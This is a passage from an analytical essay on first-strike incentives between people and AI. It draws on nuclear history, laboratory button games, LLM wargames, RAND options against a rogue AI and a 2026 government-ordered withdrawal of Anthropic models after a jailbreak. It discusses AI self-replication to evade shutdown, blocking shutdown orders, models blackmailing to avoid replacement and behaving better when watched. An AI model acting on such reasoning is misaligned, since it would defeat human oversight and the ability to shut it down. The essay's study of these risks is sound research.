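Israel's ministers had three weeks to decide in 1967, and Kennedy had almost two weeks in 1962. An AI could attack within seconds, and its operators may be asleep. People who expect to have no time to respond have more reason to shut a system down on weak evidence, or to let an automatic monitor do it for them. They face Schelling's problem of telling a bomber from a seagull, with much less time to decide. But speed may also weaken the AI's reason to attack first. If it can watch its operators closely enough to see a shutdown order coming and block it before it takes effect, it loses little by waiting until someone gives the order.

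The pressure to strike first rises on both sides while an AI is becoming able to copy itself and hide, and falls once it has done so, by which time people may have lost control. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites research in which models showed some potential to replicate on their own by copying out their weights and renting cloud servers. Hidden copies would help an AI survive an attack, much as submarines help a nuclear power's arsenal survive one. If people had a 95 percent chance of finding and stopping each of a hundred copies, again independently, they would have less than a one percent chance of stopping them all. An attack would then gain people little, and the AI would have less reason to fear one. But before the copies exist, people have a strong reason to act quickly, as Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to do while the missiles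 in Cuba were unfinished. An AI that expected this would also have reason to hurry its copying. The comparison with submarines understates the danger in one respect, because hidden copies could make more copies of themselves.

It may also be unclear who carried out an attack. Satellites would show where a nuclear missile came from, and Generous and colleagues argue that this certainty helps deter attackers. They expect AI to make some attacks much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or biological weapons with delayed effects. An AI that could make its attack look like the work of criminals would be less likely to face retaliation and so would have more reason to attack. People might blame a harmless model for an ordinary software failure and shut it down, or they might spend days arguing about whether a model was responsible and use the uncertainty as an excuse to keep a profitable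 system running.

People and AI have no tested way to signal peaceful intentions, which raises the pressure on both to strike first. Even states with long experience of each other misread such signals. Israel sent home 30,000 reservists in the last week of May 1967, and it is still unclear whether this was a trick or a way to save money. Egypt and the Soviet Union may have taken it as a sign of peace. A state can at least pull back its tanks, which makes an attack harder for some days. An AI that behaves well for a month is no less able to attack, and a dangerous one would behave the same way while waiting for a better moment.

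Knowledge is also one-sided. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behavior. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. An AI that had read those plans could better judge its chances of evading detection. But if the plans were cautious and the AI knew that people followed them, reading them could reassure it.

On the human side, many companies and governments also share control over AI, and each has its own reasons to delay. Israel's decision took about two weeks after the first postponement, even though a single cabinet made it. A company that suspends its best model may lose customers to a rival that does not. These reasons for delay lower the pressure on people to act early, and an AI that understands this has less reason to fear a coordinated shutdown.

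But an AI that faces several independent decision-makers has to worry about the most nervous of them. If five organizations can each shut it down and each has a one percent chance of doing so in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is almost five percent, and a promise from one does not bind the other four. Governments may also attack each other's systems. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months in AI could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. An AI could therefore be destroyed in a conflict between two countries even if neither thought it was misaligned.

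The largest difference is that a shutdown does far less harm than a nuclear war and people can usually reverse it, so their critical risk is much lower. Suppose peace is worth 100 to people, and acting first against an AI that is about to attack would leave them 40 better off than waiting. If a needless shutdown would leave them 2 worse off, their critical risk is 2 / (2 + 40), or about 5 percent. If it would leave them 60 worse off, as a war might, the critical risk is 60 percent. Most explanations for why preemptive wars are rare depend on how terrible it is to start one, so the historical record is a poor guide to how often people will shut down AI systems out of fear. They will probably do so far more often than states start wars, but a mistake will usually do far less harm.

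How reversibility affects the AI depends on what it expects people to do after the shutdown. If it expects them to investigate for a week and then switch it back on unchanged, it loses only a week and has little reason to resist. Reversibility then reduces the AI's incentive to strike first while increasing people's. If it expects them to retrain or replace it, the shutdown is as final for its goals as a disarming strike, and people are more likely to carry it out because they lose little by doing so.

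### Whether an AI can be deterred

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, raise a more basic objection to the nuclear comparison. Deterrence only works on an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable, self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to have those incentives. They argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect on such an AI once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

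The claim that an AI would not respond to possible losses conflicts with the fear that it would attack early because it expects to be shut down. An AI that attacks for that reason has estimated the risk of shutdown and compared what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose if the attack failed. It could therefore also take account of a threat. An AI that ignored possible losses altogether might still attack, but not because people had become more likely to shut it down.

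An AI that can weigh costs might still attack, however. A threat deters it only if it expects to do better by complying. If it expects people to delete it next month anyway, it has almost nothing to lose from being deleted after a failed attack. A patient AI with a good chance of running for years has much more to lose. Whether an AI can be deterred therefore depends partly on how people treat it when it has not attacked.

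The other claim, that people might have nothing left to threaten an AI with, describes the situation after they have lost the ability to shut it down. That could be true of an AI with its own power supply and thousands of hidden copies. As long as people can still stop most of an AI's operations after an attack, they have something to deter it with.

An AI that weighs the consequences of striking first will also notice that a side that is growing stronger usually gains by waiting. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia would become too strong to attack within several years. If they were right, Russia only needed to avoid a war until then. In the 1960s, China continued its nuclear program while American officials debated whether to bomb its facilities, and it tested its first bomb in 1964. An AI that gains new abilities and wider access every month is in a similar position.

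A rising side is in danger until it is strong enough to deter an attack. China could reasonably expect the United States to hesitate before bombing it, because a mistake could have started a major war. A company that switches off a model by mistake may lose only a few weeks of business, so an AI has less reason to expect the same hesitation.

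## Controlled experiments with people and with language models

Experimenters can change one condition and hold the rest constant, whereas historians cannot observe whether Israel would still have attacked in June 1967 if Egypt's planes had been in shelters. Since 2013, several groups of psychologists and economists have run such experiments using games in which either player may pay to disable the other.

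### An opponent who cannot strike

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the simplest of these games. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and each has a minute to decide whether to press a button. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. A player who cares only about money therefore has a reason to press only if he expects the other to.

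Half of the 32 people who played this game pressed the button. In another version, only one player had a button, and one person out of 26 pressed it. A strike cost the same and did the same harm in both versions, so the difference must come from the other player's ability to strike. This is the clearest evidence that fear alone can lead people to attack when both sides would prefer peace.

Nobody could make money by striking in either version, so the comparison separates fear from spite but not from greed. In the terms of the formal models, the predatory incentive was always negative. The experiment therefore can't show how people would treat a harmless AI if they stood to gain by shutting it down, a gain that Salib and Goldstein assume.

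Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, repeated the comparison with 140 university students in China and found a much smaller difference. Each player had 150 coins, worth 15 yuan. A strike cost the striker 10 coins and the victim 100. The button was pressed by 57 percent of players when both had one, and by 32 percent when their opponent had none. If 32 percent would have struck in any case, fear explains fewer than half of the strikes in the two-sided game.

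The instructions may have inflated the attack rate in the one-sided game. They described the button as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss, which makes little sense if the other player has no button. Some students may have been protecting themselves against a danger that did not exist, and others may have been willing to pay a small fee to hurt a stranger. Either way, it is not safe to assume that people leave harmless opponents alone.

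Liu and colleagues then let the same students choose between the red button and a blue one, which cost both players 10 coins and stopped any further attack. When the opponent could strike, 46 percent chose blue and 13 percent chose red. When the opponent could not, 11 percent chose blue and 17 percent chose red. The threat of a strike made students much more likely to disable the opponent with the blue button, but no more likely to ruin him with the red one.

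A reversible pause is closer to the blue button, and deleting a model is closer to the red one. The experiment suggests that frightened operators would mostly choose the pause if they had one, but it does not suggest that they would act less often. When threatened players had both buttons, 59 percent pressed one, about the same share as had pressed the red button when it was the only button.

### How much danger people tolerate

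Several later experiments used the same game with different payoffs. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) halved the loss from being struck and tested 176 Japanese students. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) tested 399 students, some alone and some in groups of three. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) describes experiments by Stanford professor Nir Halevy that used payoffs of a few dollars. The highest stakes were in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* (Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues, 2019), where each of 122 participants started with 3,000 yen, or about 27 dollars.

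If both players press, each has roughly an even chance of being faster, so W in the original game is the average of 1,400 and 500 yen, or 950. Striking a peaceful opponent costs 100 yen, and waiting for a hostile one costs 950 − 500 = 450 yen. Each player's critical risk is therefore 100 / (100 + 450), or 18 percent. The critical risk is even lower in the game that Liu and colleagues used, because a player who pressed too late lost only 10 coins.

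| Experiment | Each gets if both wait | Striker gets | Victim gets | Critical risk | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 150 coins | 140 | 50 | 10% | 57% |
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | 50%, and 30% in a second study |
| Halevy | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 1,000 yen | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
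| Mifune and colleagues, individuals | 500 yen | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |
| Kawada and colleagues, saline spray | 3,000 yen | 2,300 | 500 | 44% | 14% |

People generally struck less often when the critical risk was higher, as the theory predicts. The pattern is loose, and the experiments also differed in country, instructions and stakes, so the payoffs may not fully explain it.

Many players underestimated or overestimated the danger that their opponent would strike. In the original game half of the opponents struck, so a player earned an average of 1,175 yen by striking and only 1,000 by waiting. In the 2017 game only 19 percent struck, so waiting was the better choice, earning about 904 yen on average compared with 861 for striking.

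The critical risk is below 50 percent in every row, so the two players' critical risks add up to less than 100 percent. By the rule of Chassang and Padró i Miquel, small differences of judgment should then be enough to destroy the peace. Yet between 43 and 86 percent of players waited. This is more than the theory predicts, perhaps because few players followed the chain of "he thinks I think" to its end in the time they had. An AI that reasoned further might be less likely to wait.

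Expectations about a particular opponent also matter when the payoffs stay the same. In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had 320 students in the United States, China and Japan play against opponents identified only by a national flag. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 percentage points more often than Japanese ones, and Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 points more often than Chinese ones. The Americans made no distinction. In all three countries, each additional percentage point in the expected chance of attack went with 4 to 6 percent higher odds of striking.

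This looks like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but the students stated their expectations after making their choices and may have been justifying those choices. The expectations also explain too little, because Japanese students expected 62 percent of Chinese opponents and 56 percent of Japanese ones to strike, a much smaller gap than the one in their own behavior. Hostility may explain some of the remaining gap. When Jing and colleagues let the strikers switch to a button like the blue one, most did, but 24 percent of all the Japanese students still chose to take everything from a Chinese opponent.

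Halevy tested the effect of expectations more directly by varying the risk of being attacked, and people struck more often when the risk was higher. "Fear" in the theory means an estimate of this danger, and feeling afraid for some other reason apparently does not have the same effect. Participants who had just recalled a frightening experience struck 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a control group and 31 percent among those who had recalled a hopeful experience. Halevy doubts that the findings on emotion apply to governments and armies, whose procedures may override how anyone feels.

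A person's body chemistry can still affect whether they strike. Kawada and colleagues gave some participants a nasal spray of vasopressin, a hormone that many animals need to defend their territory, and the share who struck rose from 14 to 31 percent, although nothing about the opponent had changed. This resembles Schelling's example of the frightened man's trigger finger.

At a company, a group would usually decide whether to shut down a model, and groups are not reliably calmer than individuals. Mifune and colleagues found that groups of three struck about as often against another group of three as individuals did against each other, but about twice as often against a single opponent. A group lost 1,200 yen in total if its opponent struck first, while a lone opponent had only 400 to lose, which may have made the group feel more exposed. The researchers also suggest that the groups expected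 a lone player to be frightened of them and therefore dangerous. If so, a committee might shut an AI down because its members assumed the AI was afraid of them.

Kawada and colleagues had participants play again in teams of two. When one partner had been willing to strike and the other had not struck, the pair tended not to strike. Among those who got the saline spray, 12.5 percent of pairs struck, a slightly lower rate than among individuals.

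In the original experiment, almost everyone who struck did so within the first second, since waiting after deciding to strike only gives the opponent time. Strikes came so early that a warning would have been useless to the victim. *Aggression, fast and slow* reports four studies of a similar game in which people struck by default and had to reason their way to restraint, which they managed more often with members of their own group. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues found in *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* that time pressure made people more hostile and that having to write down their reasons made them less so. However, they used a version of chicken, in which fear should lead people to back down. Even when Mifune and colleagues gave everyone five minutes to think, about 40 percent of individuals still struck.

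### Arms races and declining powers

In the button game, the players' strength never changes. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far and most future income, and could not strike back. The experiment found a strong fear of pure nastiness but no pure nastiness itself, and found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. Up to 80 percent of players struck, but this figure is not comparable with the ones in the table because these players had many chances to strike.

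Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons. They paired up 228 Australian students. In each of twelve rounds, a player could earn money, buy one "rocket" for a dollar, and pay $1.50 to try to deactivate the other player. A thirteenth round gave players one last chance to strike. A striker with more rockets deactivated the other player, one with the same number deactivated both players, and one with fewer deactivated only himself. Since rockets and strikes cost money and earned none, players who cared only about money and trusted each other to be rational would have bought no rockets and never struck.

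Of the 29 pairs, 13 (45 percent) ended in a strike. One player got ahead in 17 pairs, including all 13 of these, and nine of the strikes came as soon as the lead appeared. Fear can't explain every strike, because three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to protect themselves from.

When the researchers gave one player a head start of half a rocket, the strike rate rose to 70 percent. Nine of the leaders struck in the first round. They had a use-it-or-lose-it problem, since a rival who bought a single rocket could overtake them if they did not buy one too. In four pairs, the leader neither bought a rocket nor struck at first, and lost nearly everything when the other player pulled ahead and struck.

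The pairs that kept the peace had usually moved further apart in strength. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide for the weaker player to close in one round, while 15 of the 21 strikes came at a gap of half a rocket. This resembles the worked calculation, in which fear is most dangerous while the two sides are close in strength. But the strike counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because nine of those 15 strikes came in the first round, when half a rocket was the only possible gap. Of the 12 strikes in later rounds, six came at that gap.

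Hiding each player's arsenal from the other had the largest effect. Strikes fell to 10 percent, and none occurred in the 16 pairs where one player was ahead without knowing it. In the models where a little uncertainty destroys peace, players are unsure whether the opponent will attack. Here they were also unsure whether their own attack would work, and a failed attack was ruinous, so uncertainty discouraged strikes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the same argument about why a president would hesitate to attack a nuclear rival. People unsure whether they could still shut an AI down would be restrained in this way only if a failed attempt left them worse off than no attempt.

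Abbink and colleagues also let some unequal pairs bargain over seven dollars each round as long as neither player had struck. Players who agreed on a split received their shares instead of their ordinary earnings for the round. The pair's ordinary earnings always totaled less than seven dollars. Strikes fell from 70 to 27 percent. Trade makes peace more valuable, which raises the critical risk. In the pairs that stayed at peace, nearly 90 percent of demands were for an equal split, so the stronger player rarely used his rockets to extort a better deal.

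*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tests preventive motives with a different experiment, which closely matches Goldstein's bargaining argument. A rising player makes an offer, and a declining player accepts it or fights. The odds of winning a fight then shift toward the rising player, who makes a second offer. Fights were less common when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit to a future offer, and when the players could talk or met repeatedly.

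This is the most direct laboratory evidence on the claim about human haste. People do fight because they expect to grow weaker, and they do so less when the decline is gradual, as Fearon's theory implies. When players lost a lot by fighting, preventive wars could almost disappear, depending on the rising player's first offer. That result is less reassuring for AI, because people lose much less by shutting down an AI than by fighting a war.

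All these players risked small sums against other people, and most were students. The experiments show that the mechanism is real and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often engineers would shut down a system that earns their company millions. An engineer may also be less reluctant to disable a program than a student is to ruin another student.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

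Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were more aggressive than human national security experts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more demanding simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

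The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns, mostly against each other and once each against a copy of themselves. Each model led one of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

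Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures include retaliation as well as first use. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents turned its already extreme choices into full attacks, and Claude never reached it. Two of the three cases came within five turns, in scenarios about the fear of a first strike.

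GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In the nine games without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against another model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches against other models. Claude typically escalated to about the same peak with or without a deadline. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it, some because a model that was about to lose chose a nuclear strike instead.

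The result fits the prediction that a side will wait while waiting is safe and gamble when time runs out, and a model with a known retirement date might face a similar choice. But each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. A cleaner test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline. Each model also played so few games that one or two unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

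The simulation can't separate fear from greed as motives either. Both countries had territory to win, and both could always attack, so neither was like the player without a button. Some of the models' reasoning was openly preventive. Claude, playing a power in decline, justified a nuclear threat far beyond its announced intention by arguing that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally."

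In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for most of 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth as a deadline approached. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to do what it announced, and predicted an all-out conventional mobilization instead of a nuclear attack. It is not clear that GPT-5.2 had planned the attack from the start. Either way, its record was a poor guide to its behavior once the incentives had changed. People would have the same difficulty deciding whether to be reassured by an AI that had behaved well for months.

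The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing badly. The most peaceful move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of all choices. Conflicts that resemble the game of chicken stay peaceful only if at least one side backs down. Payne suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

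These models were playing national leaders in a story about nuclear war, so their behavior doesn't show that they would resist their own shutdown in the same way. The books and films they learned from contain many stubborn leaders in that role, and nothing the models did affected whether they would keep running. A model that refuses to surrender a fictional province might still stop at once when an engineer tells it to.

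### Models that expect to be replaced

Experiments that test the claim about AI haste should vary the threat to the model itself. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models from several companies in the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. They varied whether the firm planned to replace the model and whether the firm's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either condition alone led some models to blackmail an executive, and the blackmail almost disappeared when neither was present.

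This result supports the direction of the claim, since models did more harm when they expected to be replaced. But the experiment could not show whether a threat makes models act sooner or accept worse odds, because they had no option of waiting for a better moment. The researchers also deliberately left the models few harmless ways to protect themselves, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models would do harm in ordinary use. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

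Students in the button game knew that the money was real, but it is also unclear whether the models believed the story they were given. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and about 7 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was a test. The lower rate could mean that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is watching. Even when it wrote that the situation was real, it may have been following the plot.

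None of these experiments is a first-strike contest between people and an AI. The button game could become one if a model took the second player's place against people who could shut it down. The one-sided version would be easy to adapt, since the model could face the same operators with and without a working off switch. To test for haste, the experimenters could offer the model a 60 percent chance of escaping control now or a 90 percent chance in ten turns, and vary the risk that the operators shut it down in between. If the claim is right, a higher risk should make the model choose the 60 percent chance.

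Payoffs are harder to establish for a language model than for a person. An experimenter can give a student 1,500 yen and be fairly sure that the student would rather keep it, but nobody knows what a given model would lose, by its own standards, from being switched off, or whether it would lose anything.

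## What people can shut down, and how they have acted

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The people who made these decisions had a great deal at stake, unlike the players in the laboratory games.

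### Who can stop a model today

A developer can evidently withdraw a model from customers worldwide in less than five hours, even when it thinks the order to do so is a mistake, and could probably do it faster if it wanted to. But the withdrawal only stopped customers' access. Anthropic kept both new models, left its older ones in service, and made the new ones available again on July 1.

Cloud companies also have some control. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), customers can use Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as through Anthropic. Each cloud company could presumably stop offering the model, but it would still be available from the others.

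The government could not switch the models off itself, so it used export controls, the rules that limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, and threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

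A company that fought such an order in court might keep its model running longer. A lawyer quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) thinks this order stood on "very shaky legal ground," because the government was relying on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

None of these methods reaches copies of a model on machines that nobody knows about.

### If copies are running elsewhere

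*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three options for the United States to act on its own and at short notice against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in circuits on the ground and might destroy the AI's computers. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them to let the atmosphere recover. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may offer their servers similar protection. The pulse could also cripple the power grid, which people would need to fight back. The explosions would look like a preemptive nuclear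 strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate and start the kind of war that Wohlstetter and Schelling were trying to prevent.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks officials could attempt in several ways:

- They could make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
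- They could shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be more practical. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- They could cut the physical connections. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still work.

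Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and coordinate the search without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and military operations.

The third option is to release other programs against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves as widely as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter would have whole data centers reserved for it, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But if people restrained the hunter enough to keep control of it, it might be too weak to win. Vermeer treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

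Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, which makes preventing a crisis more important, and that governments should plan a coordinated response before one occurs. Vermeer doesn't assess local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, but thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. The pessimistic conclusion therefore doesn't extend to an AI that still runs in a few known buildings.

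People have little incentive to use such drastic measures early. Suppose they would lose 100 in an AI takeover. If they set off the pulse, they would lose 90 if there was no threat. If the threat was real, the pulse would reduce their loss only from 100 to 95. Their critical risk is then 90 / (90 + 5), or about 95 percent. Now suppose they have an ordinary off switch that prevents the takeover, and they lose only 2 by using it. If the threat is real, the switch reduces their loss by 98, so their critical risk is 2 / (2 + 98), or 2 percent.

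A poor last resort also makes people quicker to use the ordinary switch. If a fallback could limit the loss from a takeover to 20, using the switch early would save them only 18, and their critical risk would rise from 2 to 10 percent. Without such a fallback, an official who accepts Vermeer's conclusion has good reason to shut down a suspicious model while that is still easy.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

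Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organizations. It released Fable to the public on June 9 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

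Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

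Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing them, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The formal order followed that afternoon.

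The government's stated reason was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models and misuse them. Officials had asked the National Security Agency to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof." Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested the claims in Amazon's report, in which Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

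Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the public evidence indicates that the jailbreak was minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own software ask every day.

Fear of the model may not have been the only motive. Earlier in the year the government had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this feud explains the order better than alarm about Fable. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied a connection. He said the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to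 fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, after a dispute over which organizations had access to Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The company was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and was preparing to go public. A FutureSearch forecaster's pessimistic estimate of its value after 90 days was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from only one forecaster, but they suggest that investors had more reason to fear a long ban than a short one.

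Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned 19 days after the order, on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a separate program that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them.

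The withdrawal was preventive with respect to hackers, because officials feared what people might do with the model later and neither side described an attack in progress. As an action against the AI, it was neither preventive nor preemptive, because nobody suggested that the model was about to act on its own or resist being shut down. The government was not losing its ability to stop the model either. If it had sent the same letter a week later, Anthropic would have been just as able to comply, and the only added harm would have been whatever damage hackers did in that week.

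The case therefore doesn't confirm the claim about human haste, which concerns people who are losing the power to shut an AI down. It does show that officials will use an easy shutdown switch within a day or so, on disputed evidence, even when they could safely keep it for later. This makes the claim harder to test, because if people hurriedly shut down a more dangerous model next year, it may be difficult to tell whether they did so because they were losing that power or would have done it anyway.

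How the episode would affect an AI that learned of it depends on which part the AI gave more weight. A few phone calls led to a shutdown the next day, which is a reason to expect more shutdowns. But the model came back in less than three weeks, and the repair Anthropic described was to the screening program, so an AI that expected the same treatment would have little reason to resist.

### Officials in a simulated AI attack

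RAND has tested how officials might respond to a much worse situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were researchers and analysts.

In the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had started to take over factories.

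In all four exercises, participants worried about further attacks and said uncertainty about them would push them toward more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also wanted to shut down any machines that might be infected and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attackers reached it. This supports the claim about human haste better than the June withdrawal does, because the participants thought they might soon lose control of more systems.

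But people had already died in the scenario, so the exercise is weak evidence of what officials would do if they had only a warning. The participants also did not have to live with the disruption they recommended. They knew it would be harmful, but they had no estimates of its effects on the economy and society and asked for them.

The participants had little ability to carry out a shutdown. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, whether they could shut down only those, or how to coordinate with the companies that built and operated them, some of which would be abroad. Several participants thought a shutdown switch would have to be built into each machine's hardware, since an attacker might already control its software.

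Participants also disagreed about whom to act against. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to preempt Chinese action around Taiwan. But if an AI had acted on its own, they would need China's help to stop it from spreading. They could not easily confront China and seek its help at the same time. In the week before they knew who was responsible, frightened officials could have struck first at the wrong opponent, and a conflict with China would have given the AI more time.

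The advisers did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of military networks. These measures resemble the blue button in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which prevented further attacks at a small cost to both players.

### Why people might act too late

Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable at any time on June 12 but did so only after the government ordered it to. Its request for more time and information was reasonable, given how weak the evidence looked. Early evidence that a model was preparing to escape would also be ambiguous, so a developer warned of it would probably make the same request, and that delay could be disastrous.

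A developer also has more to lose from a shutdown than the government does, and less to gain. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $5 billion, and that the model would do $1 trillion of damage if it escaped, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. If withdrawal would certainly prevent the escape, the developer should withdraw the model when it thinks the chance of escape is above 5 / 20, or 25 percent. A government that counts all the damage should want the model withdrawn when the chance is above 5 / 1000, or half a percent. If both thought the chance was 10 percent, the government would want the model withdrawn and the developer would want to keep it running.

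Commercial interest does not always stop people from reporting a problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, yet Amazon still reported the jailbreak. But Jassy may not have expected the government to react so strongly, and other investors may now be more careful about what they mention on a call.

People may also disbelieve a real warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated. Developers hear about many jailbreaks, most of them minor, so they have good reason to discount the next one.

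Warnings that a model is escaping control may be even harder to judge. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagree about which abilities would let an AI escape control and about what the best warning signs are. Somani and colleagues also reviewed AI companies' safety policies in 2025 and found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

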